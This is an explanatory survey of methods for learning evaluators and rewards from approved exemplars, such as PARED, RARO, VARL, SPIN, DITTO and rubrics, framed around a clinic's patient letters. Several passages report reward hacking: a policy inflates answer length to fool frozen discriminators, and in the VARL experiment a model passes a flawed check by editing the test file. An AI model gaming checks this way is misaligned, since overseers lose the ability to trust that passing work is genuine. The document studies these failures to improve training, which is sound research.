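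Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the sixteen answers were too similar for selection to help much. Their control experiment points to a second explanation. GPT-5.1 wrote the exemplars, so the discriminators could score well partly by recognising its style. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the exemplar instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 in the original test with both audiences pooled. A clinic that gets a high AUC should therefore check whether its discriminator can also rank drafts written by one model.

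### What training on PARED achieved

The reward looked more useful as a training signal. The table splits the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rates by audience. It also adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs that rank an exemplar above one of the policy's saved outputs. The direct reward is the plain average of the two model-written scores.

| Training | Exemplars | Adults | Children |
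|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4,000 | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Direct reward | – | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| PARED | 4,000 | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 4,000 | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 4,000 | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 4,000 | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 500 | 46.9% | 68.6% |
| PARED | 500 | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 500 | 57.8% | 72.8% |

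With 4,000 exemplars, PARED after fine-tuning did best for both audiences. Its lead over DPO was small (85.8% to 82.0% with the audiences pooled), and the confidence intervals overlap. With 500 exemplars, PARED alone did best for adults, and PARED after fine-tuning did best for children.

PARED lost its advantage over the direct reward when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Applied after fine-tuning, PARED won 61.8% of the time and the direct reward won 75.9%. On another set of prompts, with exemplars written by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED raised the Qwen model's win rate to 71.7% without fine-tuning and 66.6% with it, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

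Closer imitation also doesn't fully explain the gains. When training started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, its answers moved away from the exemplars. The measured distance between the answers' features and the exemplars' features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the judge came to prefer the answers. The judge may have been rewarding qualities that the exemplars had only moderately or not at all.

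### How a frozen reward made answers longer

The study's clearest result is that training against frozen discriminators made the answers much longer. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, froze them and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on the reward. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the exemplars averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, which means the discriminators nearly always scored the model's long answers above the exemplars.

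This happened because length had positive weights for both audiences. For adults, growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to an answer's log-odds of being an exemplar, before any interaction with other features, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. This may have been a reasonable fit within the range of the original data, but the policy moved well outside that range. It did so even though log D levels off, probably because the KL penalty was weak enough (β = 0.01) that small gains in log D still outweighed it.

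Refitting the discriminators during training stopped most of the growth in answer length. Answers reached only 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate against the original model was 85.8% instead of 58.1%. But deleting length from the features worked almost as well. Without it, the policy won 83.7% of the time with frozen discriminators and 84.6% with refitted ones. Refitting is the more general remedy because nobody has to guess which feature the policy will exploit. If the engineer can already identify that feature from the weights, removing it is simpler and leaves a discriminator that still works as an evaluator.

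No people took part in the main steps of the experiment. Language models wrote the exemplars from instructions about each audience, scored two of the features and judged the results. The study therefore shows that a small reward can capture some of the effect of instructions on one model's answers, in a form that another model judges favourably. It doesn't show that eight features would capture what a group of doctors values, and doctors' letters would be less consistent than GPT-5.1's. The warning about length should apply more readily to exemplars written by people, because the problem comes from optimising a frozen reward and not from who wrote the exemplars.

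### Judging a draft beside an exemplar

PARED's discriminator judges one answer at a time without reasoning about it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a language model as the discriminator, which they call a critic, and have it write out its reasoning before it gives a judgment. They found that a critic that judges single answers becomes unreliable as the policy improves. In the limit, its judgments are no better than chance, so the policy learns from random rewards.

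The RARO method shows a critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, in random order, and the critic either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and a smaller amount for a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer and a set amount for a tie. When the two answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a steady reward instead of one that depends on the critic's guess. This partly addresses the positive-unlabelled problem, because the critic no longer has to call a good answer from the policy bad.

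The same language model serves as both the policy and the critic. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of earlier answers, to keep the policy from cycling through a few strategies that fool the critic.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset, and Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. A program can check answers to the mathematics problems and the puzzle, so the researchers could compare RARO with training on the results of those checks. GPT-5 judged the model's poems against expert ones.

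| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

After training, the critic also helped select answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the DeepMath problems with one attempt at each, and 53.6% when it made sixteen attempts and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament. This is better evidence of a useful evaluator than a high AUC, because the critic had to choose between answers from the same model. The clinic would also need it to choose between letters from the same model, since a new patient has no approved letter to compare them with.

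Much of this seems to depend on the critic's reasoning. Without it, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as fine-tuning. Judging single answers instead of pairs gave 36.9%, and removing ties gave 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

RARO was less stable on poetry, where there is no single right answer. The rewards of both the critic and the policy oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may choose very different answers at different stages, and that it is hard to extract a stable set of standards from its explanations. A clinic might therefore get a different evaluator depending on when it saved the critic, and no saved version would necessarily match the doctors.

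### Combining the discriminator with a check for correctness

A program can easily check some of what the doctors want from a letter, such as the right laboratory values and the appointment date. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with a discriminator. In its method, VARL, an output that fails the check gets no reward, and one that passes gets the discriminator's score, D.

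They chose D over the log-odds because an output that fails the check earns zero. The average log-odds of the policy's outputs equals −KL(policy ‖ exemplars), so it can't be positive, and a policy with a negative average could raise its reward by failing more often. Log D has the same problem because it is always negative. D lies between 0 and 1, so passing is never worse than failing, and no single output can earn an enormous reward.

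The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check. Otherwise it could tell exemplars from the model's outputs by spotting failures, and it would learn little about style. The model's correct outputs are deliberately labelled 0, which makes sense when the check handles correctness. But an output in exactly the right style still gets the label 0, so the positive-unlabelled problem remains. Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

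Two of their three experiments used exemplars written by people. The first used 22,000 corrections that programmers had made to faulty code. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the programmers'. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite an instruction not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't make the code more accurate, evidently because the discriminator had learned what human corrections look like but not whether they work.

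The second experiment used 25,000 popular stories from Reddit. As the check, another language model judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as scored by a different, stronger judge. Training on the verdicts alone achieved a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. For a stakeholder who wants variety, VARL is probably the better choice despite its slightly lower win rate.

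When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories kept growing and shrinking. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the win rate. The clinic could likewise use descriptions of each letter's tone and structure, although someone would have to decide what the descriptions include.

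In the third experiment, the model had to solve number puzzles, but a flaw in the check let it pass by editing the test file instead. Trained on the check alone, it cheated in more than 96% of cases. With VARL, it cheated in 1% of cases, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased early in VARL training and then fell, perhaps because the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. A language model wrote the exemplars, and about 10% of them also cheated, so the discriminator didn't need every exemplar to be free of cheating.

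VARL is attractive for the clinic because its check can correct for a mistake in the archive. A discriminator trained on letters that often omit the appointment date will favour letters without one, but such a letter would fail the check and receive no reward. The number of exemplars is a harder problem, since VARL's smallest training set had 15,000 and Damani and colleagues leave smaller sets to future work.

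## Treating each exemplar as the winner of a comparison

The clinic has no rejected letters, but an engineer can create them by having the model write its own letter for each of the 300 records. The engineer marks the doctor's letter as the winner and the model's as the loser, then trains on the pair as if a doctor had compared the two, though nobody reads the model's letters. This is appealing because the clinic can then use any method for learning from comparisons without changing it.

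### Direct preference optimisation

The usual choice is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which already appeared as a baseline for PARED. RLHF first fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single step can do both. They used the same rearrangement that gives a utility from a density ratio, with the policy in place of the exemplars and β in place of b. The reward is then β · log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference. For a winner w and a loser l, it is

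−log sigmoid(β · log(π(w|x) / ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / ref(l|x)))

The quantity β · log(π/ref) is the policy's implicit reward. It measures how much more probable a letter is under the trained policy than under the reference.

Suppose β = 0.1, and the reference gives an approved letter a log-probability of −200 and the model's draft −180. Training moves these to −190 and −185. The implicit rewards are then 1.0 for the approved letter and −0.5 for the draft, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. But the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the draft as the approved letter, because the draft started with a much higher probability.

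Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. As with the reward-model loss, a pair has less influence once the winner is well ahead. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the model degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF.

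### SPIN's rounds of self-play

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied almost the same loss to exemplars. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model already fine-tuned on the exemplars and repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to each exemplar's prompt.
2. Each exemplar becomes the winner of a pair, with the model's answer as the loser.
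3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with the current model as the reference.
4. The trained copy becomes the current model.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model learns to tell exemplars from the old model's answers. They write λ instead of β. They prove that if the policy already matches the exemplars' distribution, no change can lower the loss, and that if it doesn't match, some value of λ leaves room for improvement. They also work out where one fully trained round would end:

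next policy ∝ current policy · (exemplars / current policy)^(1/λ)

The ratio in brackets is the density ratio, so the implicit reward from one round equals the log-odds of the ideal discriminator, up to a constant. λ controls how far the policy moves. In the cholesterol example, the drafts are 50% short, 30% detailed and 20% personal, and the exemplars are 40%, 35% and 25%. With λ = 1, the policy matches the exemplars after one round. With λ = 2, it moves about halfway, to 45%, 33% and 22%. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 31%, 39% and 30%, then returns to 50%, 30% and 20% in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two. Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, which dampens these swings. Chen and colleagues also suggest raising λ as the policy gets close to the exemplars.

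Over four rounds, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. The exemplars were 50,000 UltraChat dialogues. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average and the second 1.32. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning over the full dataset gained less than 1%. After two rounds, SPIN beat a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

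For example, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the fine-tuned model made up exact percentages. The exemplar included an admission of having no current data, and after one round of SPIN the model's answer did too.

These were good results for early 2024, but the conditions were favourable. The UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI models that were much stronger than the model in training, so the exemplar was probably the better answer in most pairs. A clinic that uses a recent language model can't assume this about letters written by busy doctors.

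### DITTO and very small sets of exemplars

SPIN's 50,000 exemplars are also far more than a clinic has. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) aims to teach a model one person's taste from fewer than ten exemplars. Its method, DITTO, briefly fine-tunes the model on the exemplars and then trains it with DPO. Every ten training steps, the current model writes ten new answers to each prompt.

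DITTO also keeps the answers from earlier checkpoints, which are saved stages of the model. It ranks the exemplars first, then the latest answers, then older answers from newest to oldest. In each batch, 70% of pairs put an exemplar above one of the latest answers, 20% put an exemplar above an older answer, and 10% put a newer answer above an older one. Without the last kind, training would penalize every answer except a handful of exemplars. Using those pairs relies on the model improving over time, which Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee. In their tests, performance dipped slightly at the second round before rising.

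They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each of 20 authors, using seven emails, blog posts or news articles per author. They then gave GPT-4 another text by the same author and asked which of two outputs sounded more like that text.

In a second test, 16 people each wrote four exemplar emails, starting from GPT-4's drafts if they wished. They tended to change nearly half of each draft. Each person then made 20 blind choices between outputs for two new tasks. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

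| Method | Emails and blogs (GPT-4 judge) | News (GPT-4 judge) | Emails (the 16 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-4, with the exemplars in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt the person wrote | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with the task alone | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

The people's choices are better evidence than GPT-4's judgments, although there were only 320 choices and many of the participants were PhD students. GPT-4 judged only whether a text resembled the author's writing, and an author may not much like the way they write. It was also right only 82% of the time when it had to tell an author's text from another person's.

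DITTO's ranking of checkpoints against each other mattered little. Without those pairs, its win rate on emails and blogs fell from 70.1% to 68.1%. Dropping the pairs of exemplars and older answers lowered it to 63.6%, and generating all the losing answers at the start lowered it to 57.3%. Replacing the reference model in every round, as SPIN does, lowered it the most, to 45.8%. With so few exemplars, a fixed reference model probably keeps the model being trained from overfitting.

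To test exemplars against real comparisons, one of the researchers also wrote four exemplars and judged 500 pairs of outputs. DPO on pairs from the original model never matched DITTO. Even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the four exemplars, 500 weren't enough to match it. This test involved only one person, but a plausible explanation is that if both outputs are far from anything she would write, we learn little about what she wants from her choice between them.

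A doctor with seven letters she is proud of could use DITTO in much the same way, but the model might lose other skills. Some DITTO models refused to write programs, and one replied that it had no idea how to code. Shaikh and colleagues got around this by storing what the model learned in a small add-on that they could switch off for other tasks.

### Attempts to stabilise self-play

SPIN has proved unreliable over several rounds. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, its MT-Bench score collapsed in the second round. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's average benchmark score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell.

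They blame the loss, which depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. If the model's answer is identical to the exemplar, the gap is always zero, so every policy has the same loss and the model learns nothing from the pair. That is true, but two long letters are almost never identical. Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN's loss still has its minimum at the current policy when the distributions match but the texts differ. The trouble may instead come from the limited number of exemplars. Every pair still labels the exemplar as better, so a model that can no longer find a real difference can lower its loss by memorising the exemplars.

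SPACE replaces the comparison with a classification. The model has to judge each text separately, and the probability it gives to a text being an exemplar is

D = π / (π + μ · π_old)

where π_old is the previous round's policy and μ is the number of model answers per exemplar. The policy therefore acts as its own discriminator, with no separate classifier to train. With 50,000 exemplars, SPACE did better than fine-tuning on 200,000, and its scores were steadier than SPIN's from round to round. On one model, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 37.7% to 46.0%.

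Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, kept the comparisons and added an older answer to each pair. Their method, T-SPIN, ranks the exemplar above the current model's answer, and the current model's answer above one from the initial model. The model can still learn from the second comparison when it can no longer learn from the first. This ranking resembles DITTO's ranking of checkpoints and also assumes that later answers are better.

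T-SPIN also removes the reference from the loss. Wang and colleagues found that SPIN could give exemplars higher implicit rewards than the model's own answers even when the model was still less likely to generate the exemplars, as in the example with log-probabilities of −190 and −185. Without a reference, a text's score is a multiple of its log-probability, so the model is more likely to generate a text with a higher score. With a quarter of the exemplars, T-SPIN matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full set and did better on some tasks.

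The change makes T-SPIN less suitable as an evaluator, because shorter letters tend to have higher log-probability. T-SPIN also keeps changing the policy after it matches the exemplars, because the second comparison still pushes it away from the first model's answers, including any that the doctors would have approved.

### When the model's draft is better than the exemplar

All of these methods except SPACE assume that the exemplar is the better of the two. This assumption can fail in the earlier clinic example, where 90% of the starting model's drafts include the appointment date but only 80% of the approved letters do. Suppose the drafts and approved letters are otherwise equally good, and any doctor comparing two of them would choose the one with the date.

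If the engineer pairs approved letters with drafts at random, both letters include the date or both omit it in 74% of pairs. In 18%, only the draft has the date, so the assumed label is wrong. In the other 8%, only the approved letter has it, and the label is right. So 69% of the pairs that differ teach the model to leave the date out.

As before, the model learns an implicit reward about 0.81 higher for letters without a date. With β = 1, a fully trained policy would leave out the date in 20% of letters, as the doctors do. With β = 0.1, it would leave it out in 99.7%. If the doctors value a letter with a date at 1 and one without at 0, the average value falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with β = 1 and to 0.003 with β = 0.1. DITTO used an even smaller β of 0.05, but stopped after 40 training steps, long before it could reach such an extreme.

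DPO's weighting makes the problem worse. Suppose the model has learned that dates matter, and gives a draft with the date an implicit reward 2 points higher than the exemplar's. The loss counts this as a large error and gives the pair a weight of 0.88. If the model had wrongly preferred the exemplar by 2 points, the weight would have been 0.12. Mislabelled pairs therefore have the most influence when the model ranks them correctly.

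Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their labels hold only on average, because a good writer's exemplars can be better overall without winning every pair. They add that earlier work often uses such labels and that the labels did well in their experiments. Using them is reasonable when the errors are random, because random errors shrink the learned gaps without changing the order. A forgotten date is a systematic error, and it reverses the order. SPACE would have the same problem, because a classifier learns the same density ratio.

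The engineer can check how often this happens by showing the doctors 30 of the pairs, without saying which letter is the exemplar. Their choices would also be the clinic's first real comparisons. If the doctors often prefer the drafts, the assumed labels will do more harm than good.

### Whether an evaluator can rank a letter above the exemplars

An evaluator can give a letter a higher score than any exemplar, as PARED's frozen discriminators did with overlong answers. It is harder to determine whether such a score can be right.

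The case for it is that evaluators learn from features, and features can occur in new combinations. Suppose one doctor's letters are warm but vague about the next step, another's are precise but cold, and the model's drafts are neither warm nor precise. An evaluator that learns to value both qualities will give its highest score to a letter that is warm and precise, although neither doctor has written one. A ranking of checkpoints could also help, because it shows a direction of improvement that the evaluator can extrapolate. Shaikh and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which a system that learned from ranked demonstrations outperformed the demonstrator.

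They also give a condition under which DITTO's policy would be better than its exemplars. With r as the person's true reward and α as the strength of the KL penalty, it is

best policy's objective − exemplars' average r > α · KL(learned ‖ best) − α · KL(learned ‖ reference)

The best policy's objective is its average reward minus its KL penalty. The condition is correct, but it only rearranges the claim that the learned policy has a higher average reward than the exemplars, and nobody can check it without knowing r. It also fits poorly with DITTO's labels, which Shaikh and colleagues justify by defining the expert as the policy with the highest average reward. No policy can have a higher average reward than that expert, although one could beat a few exemplars that happened to be poor.

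One objection to this approach is that the exemplar wins every comparison with a draft, so the data never include a draft that a doctor preferred to the exemplar. Any score above the exemplars must come from how the network generalises. Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of exemplars limits how well SPIN can perform. Sun and van der Schaar make the related point that systems that learn only from recorded behaviour, and can't try anything new, may struggle to improve on what the data contain. SPIN and DITTO do try new outputs, but they label each one worse than the exemplar without anyone looking at it.

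The answer depends on whether the aim is to beat the average exemplar or the best one. A policy can beat the average by writing the better kinds of letter more often, without writing any new kind. With the drafts as the reference and b = 1, the doctors' mix of cholesterol letters has an average utility of 0.02, while a policy that writes 2% short, 42% detailed and 56% personal letters gets about 0.19. The exemplars directly support this improvement, provided that the reference is right and the doctors' errors are random.

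Beating the best exemplar is more speculative. The evaluator might correctly give high scores to letters that are both warm and precise, but it might also keep raising the score as letters get warmer, because its data include no letters that gush. The DITTO study doesn't show which is more likely, because its participants never compared the model's emails with their own. Testing this at the clinic would require showing a doctor the highest-scoring draft next to the best approved letter.

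### Comparing the three surrogate objectives

With unlimited data, fully flexible models and the same reference, learning by likelihood, by classification and by assumed comparisons would all recover the same log density ratio, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, so all three would learn to leave out the date. In practice, they differ in how they use the model's outputs and in what training produces.

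| Objective | What it counts as bad | Where it stops | Reusable evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Kinds of letter that the policy writes more often than the doctors do | When the policy's outputs match the exemplars on everything the reward can measure | Yes, a separate reward network, though late versions may barely distinguish between drafts |
| Classification | Any output that the discriminator can tell from an exemplar | At chance accuracy if the engineer keeps refitting the discriminator; if it is frozen, where the KL penalty balances the reward | Yes, if the engineer saves a discriminator from before it reaches chance |
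| Assumed comparisons | Every output paired with an exemplar, and in DITTO and T-SPIN also older outputs paired with newer ones | SPIN: when the policy matches the exemplars. DITTO: after a set number of steps | Only an implicit one, which needs both the policy and its reference to score a letter |

Assumed comparisons are the easiest to set up because they need neither a reward network nor reinforcement learning, but they are a weaker choice for an engineer who wants an evaluator. SPIN's implicit reward did worse than guessing on RewardBench. Zeng and colleagues attribute their likelihood method's better result to keeping the reward and the policy in separate networks, although SPIN's instability in their tests may explain part of the difference. A clinic that wants to score letters from several models would still do better to train a separate reward network.

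## Evaluators that put the exemplars into words

A doctor who disagrees with a reward network's score can't inspect the network to find out why it gave that score, or correct the network. PARED's eight named features were easier to inspect, but mostly for engineers. If a language model judges instead, its standard can be ordinary text that doctors can read and edit. This text can be the approved letters, placed in the model's prompt, or a list of criteria drawn from them.

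### Approved letters in a judge's prompt

A judge that works from exemplars in its prompt needs no training. For each new patient, the engineer's program would:

1. find the approved letters whose records are most like the new one;
2. put those letters into a language model's prompt, together with the new record and the drafts;
3. ask the model to explain how each draft compares with the approved letters, and then to score it.

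The model's training on a large amount of text makes up for some of what the archive lacks, because the model can recognize bad letters to some extent without being shown any. But its scores then mix the doctors' preferences with preferences it picked up in training.

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a more structured judge that can adjust to different people's values. Each person's values are represented as a target profile. In one test, the profile set how helpful, correct, coherent, complex and verbose an answer should be, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For each attribute, the judge's prompt contained a definition and five scored examples from similar questions. The judge gave a reason and a score for all the candidate answers side by side, and a formula then picked the answer whose scores were closest to the profile.

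An answer counted as right if its human ratings were the closest to the profile. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this method picked the right answer 68.4% of the time, averaged over 50 profiles. The same model's accuracy was 57.2% when its prompt only described the profile in words. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.0% and 52.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

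Adding the examples themselves raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points, even though each one came with scores, which the clinic's letters don't have. Adams and colleagues also tried showing the model similar questions with just the correct choice marked, which is closer to a bare exemplar. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points in one case and fell by up to 2.6 in the others. These tests used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn more from examples. GPT-4 did write more like the writers in the DITTO study when its prompt included their texts, but this doesn't show that examples would help it judge a style.

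### Turning edits into written preferences

Edits give a language model something more specific to explain than a finished letter. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework called PRELUDE, in which a writing assistant infers a description of the user's preference from past edits. Their algorithm, CIPHER, would work like this at the clinic:

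1. Find the past records most like the new one, and the notes on the doctor's preferences stored with them.
2. Have a language model merge these notes into one, such as "plain words, reassurance first".
3. Write a draft with the merged note in the prompt, and let the doctor edit it.
4. If she changed more than a set amount, ask the model what preference would explain her edits, and store the answer with the record. Otherwise, store the note that produced the draft.

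Without the threshold in the last step, the model would have to explain untouched drafts and would wrongly conclude that the doctor has no preferences. CIPHER aims to minimise the total edit distance, the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each draft into its final version.

The researchers ran 200 rounds of summarising and 200 of email writing, with GPT-4 playing the user. The user's hidden preference depended on the kind of document. For Wikipedia pages it was brief bullet points, for example, and for emails to friends it was an informal tone with no closing. Of the methods compared, CIPHER produced drafts that needed the least editing on both tasks, and its notes were significantly similar to the hidden preferences. CIPHER doesn't change the model's weights, and the user can read or rewrite any note. Gao and colleagues used the notes to write drafts,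 but an engineer could also put them in a judge's prompt.

The simulated user's tastes were written descriptions from the start, so the experiment couldn't include tastes that nobody can put into words. Real doctors may also sign a mediocre letter because fixing it would take too long, and CIPHER would treat that as satisfaction. Edit distance is also a crude measure of how much an edit matters, since correcting a wrong dose may change only one token while rewording a greeting may change ten.

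### From approved answers to a rubric

An engineer can also have a model write down the standard once, as a rubric, and then apply it to every draft. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score(x, y) = Σ wₖ · v(x, y, cₖ)

Each cₖ is a criterion, such as "gives the date of the next appointment", and wₖ is its weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. A language model checks the draft against each criterion, and v is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 otherwise. CoVal also scored answers by adding up criteria, but people rated those criteria directly. Here a model has to infer them from exemplars.

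Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read each question with a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model then rated a policy's answers against these criteria, and they trained the policy on those ratings. In the experiment below, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against rubrics written by physicians.

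| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote from one good answer therefore worked about as well as one that people wrote. But rubrics written without the good answer produced most of the improvement, raising the score from 23.9% to 32.0%. Including the answer added another 3.9 points. The model had evidently already learned a lot about good medical advice. A clinic whose doctors have unusual standards would depend more on the exemplars. HealthBench also favours training on rubrics, because it scores answers with rubrics.

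Another difficulty is that each rubric applied to only one question. The clinic has no approved letter for a new patient, so it needs criteria that apply to many patients. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for all questions, with items such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than question-specific rubrics. A separate rubric for each type of test result might be a reasonable compromise.

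Exams are an easier case than approved letters, because an official answer is written to show what earns marks, while an approved letter contains many things that had nothing to do with its approval. *BLUEX v2* (2026) marks answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using criteria that a model derives from the official expected answers. The model's marks agreed well with people's, with a kappa (a measure that works like Krippendorff's alpha) of about 0.69.

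*Auto-Rubric* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) reduce this problem by inferring criteria from pairs of a better and a worse answer, so a property that both answers share is less likely to become a criterion. *CDRRM* also warns that earlier methods often produced overlapping criteria. If a rubric lists "friendly" and "warm" separately, it may count the same quality twice. The clinic could pair its approved letters with a model's drafts, but some of those drafts would be better than the letters.

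### How a doctor strikes out an accident

Suppose an engineer gives a language model three approved letters about slightly raised cholesterol. All three explain the result in plain words, give the date of the next test, suggest a change to the patient's diet and stay under 160 words. The model turns these properties into a rubric, which the engineer uses to score two drafts for a new patient.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft M | Draft N |
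|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the result in plain words | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the date of the next test | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a change the patient can make | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Has fewer than 160 words | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **0.80** |

Draft M has 230 words because this patient also has diabetes. A doctor who reads the rubric sees immediately that the three letters were short because those patients had nothing else wrong with them. She doesn't mind a longer letter when there is more to explain, so she deletes the last criterion. The program then divides the other weights by 0.75 to make them add up to 1 again. Without any retraining, draft M now scores 1.00 and draft N scores 0.73.

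Coincidences like this are common in small samples. If 60% of the clinic's letters have fewer than 160 words, three letters chosen at random will all be that short about 22% of the time. A letter has many incidental properties, and if twenty of them were each this common, about four would appear in all three letters by chance. With ten letters, the chance for each property falls to 0.6%. The lawyers' paragraph would still become a criterion, so a doctor has to strike that out as well.

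A rubric can also expose a systematic mistake, such as the forgotten appointment date. A language model that compares the approved letters with the starting model's drafts might propose "leaves out the appointment date" as a criterion. Any doctor reading the rubric would remove that criterion, but a reward network would learn it without anyone noticing. This is probably the best argument for putting an evaluator into words.

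When the prompt contains the letters themselves instead of a rubric, the doctor has no written criterion to delete. She can add a longer letter to the examples or write that length doesn't matter, but she can't see which properties the judge picked up. Even with a rubric, deleting the criterion about length may not fully work, because a judge biased toward short letters may be more likely to rate them as plain.

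### What people learn from correcting an evaluator

The doctor in this example knew immediately that length didn't matter, but people often work out what they think only after seeing several cases. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a system built around this idea, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment.

In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent behaved respectfully as it collected apples and garbage on a small grid, where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. The system sorted more than 1,000 recorded runs into groups and showed one from each, so that people saw varied behaviour, both good and bad. After they explained their judgments, GPT-4 Turbo proposed features that the judgments might depend on, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggested others to consider,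 such as stealing apples. The system then requested feedback on an uncertain case, a run for which it gave "respectful" and "disrespectful" similar probabilities. The finished reward model was a prompt containing everything the person had said. A language model used this prompt to label new runs as respectful or not.

In the second study, the researchers asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. In both studies, they tested the evaluators on 20 cases per person. The table gives accuracy, adjusted in the first study for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful runs.

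| Evaluator | Respect | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

For respect, the dialogue worked better with four examples per person than a network did with 30. People disagreed a lot about what counted as respectful (a kappa of 0.336). They mentioned 12 considerations, and only one pair of participants used the same set. They agreed more about the self-driving cars (0.460), and the networks did much better there. The inputs were also easier to learn from, because a list of 26 numbers described each dilemma.

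Better explanations may account for only part of the improvement from the dialogue. Many participants' idea of respect changed during it, sometimes because of the system's suggestions, and they labelled the test cases afterwards. The second row of the table uses only what they said before those suggestions, so it may describe a standard they had since abandoned. At the clinic, a system that proposes criteria could similarly help a doctor discover what she already values, or lead her to value something new.

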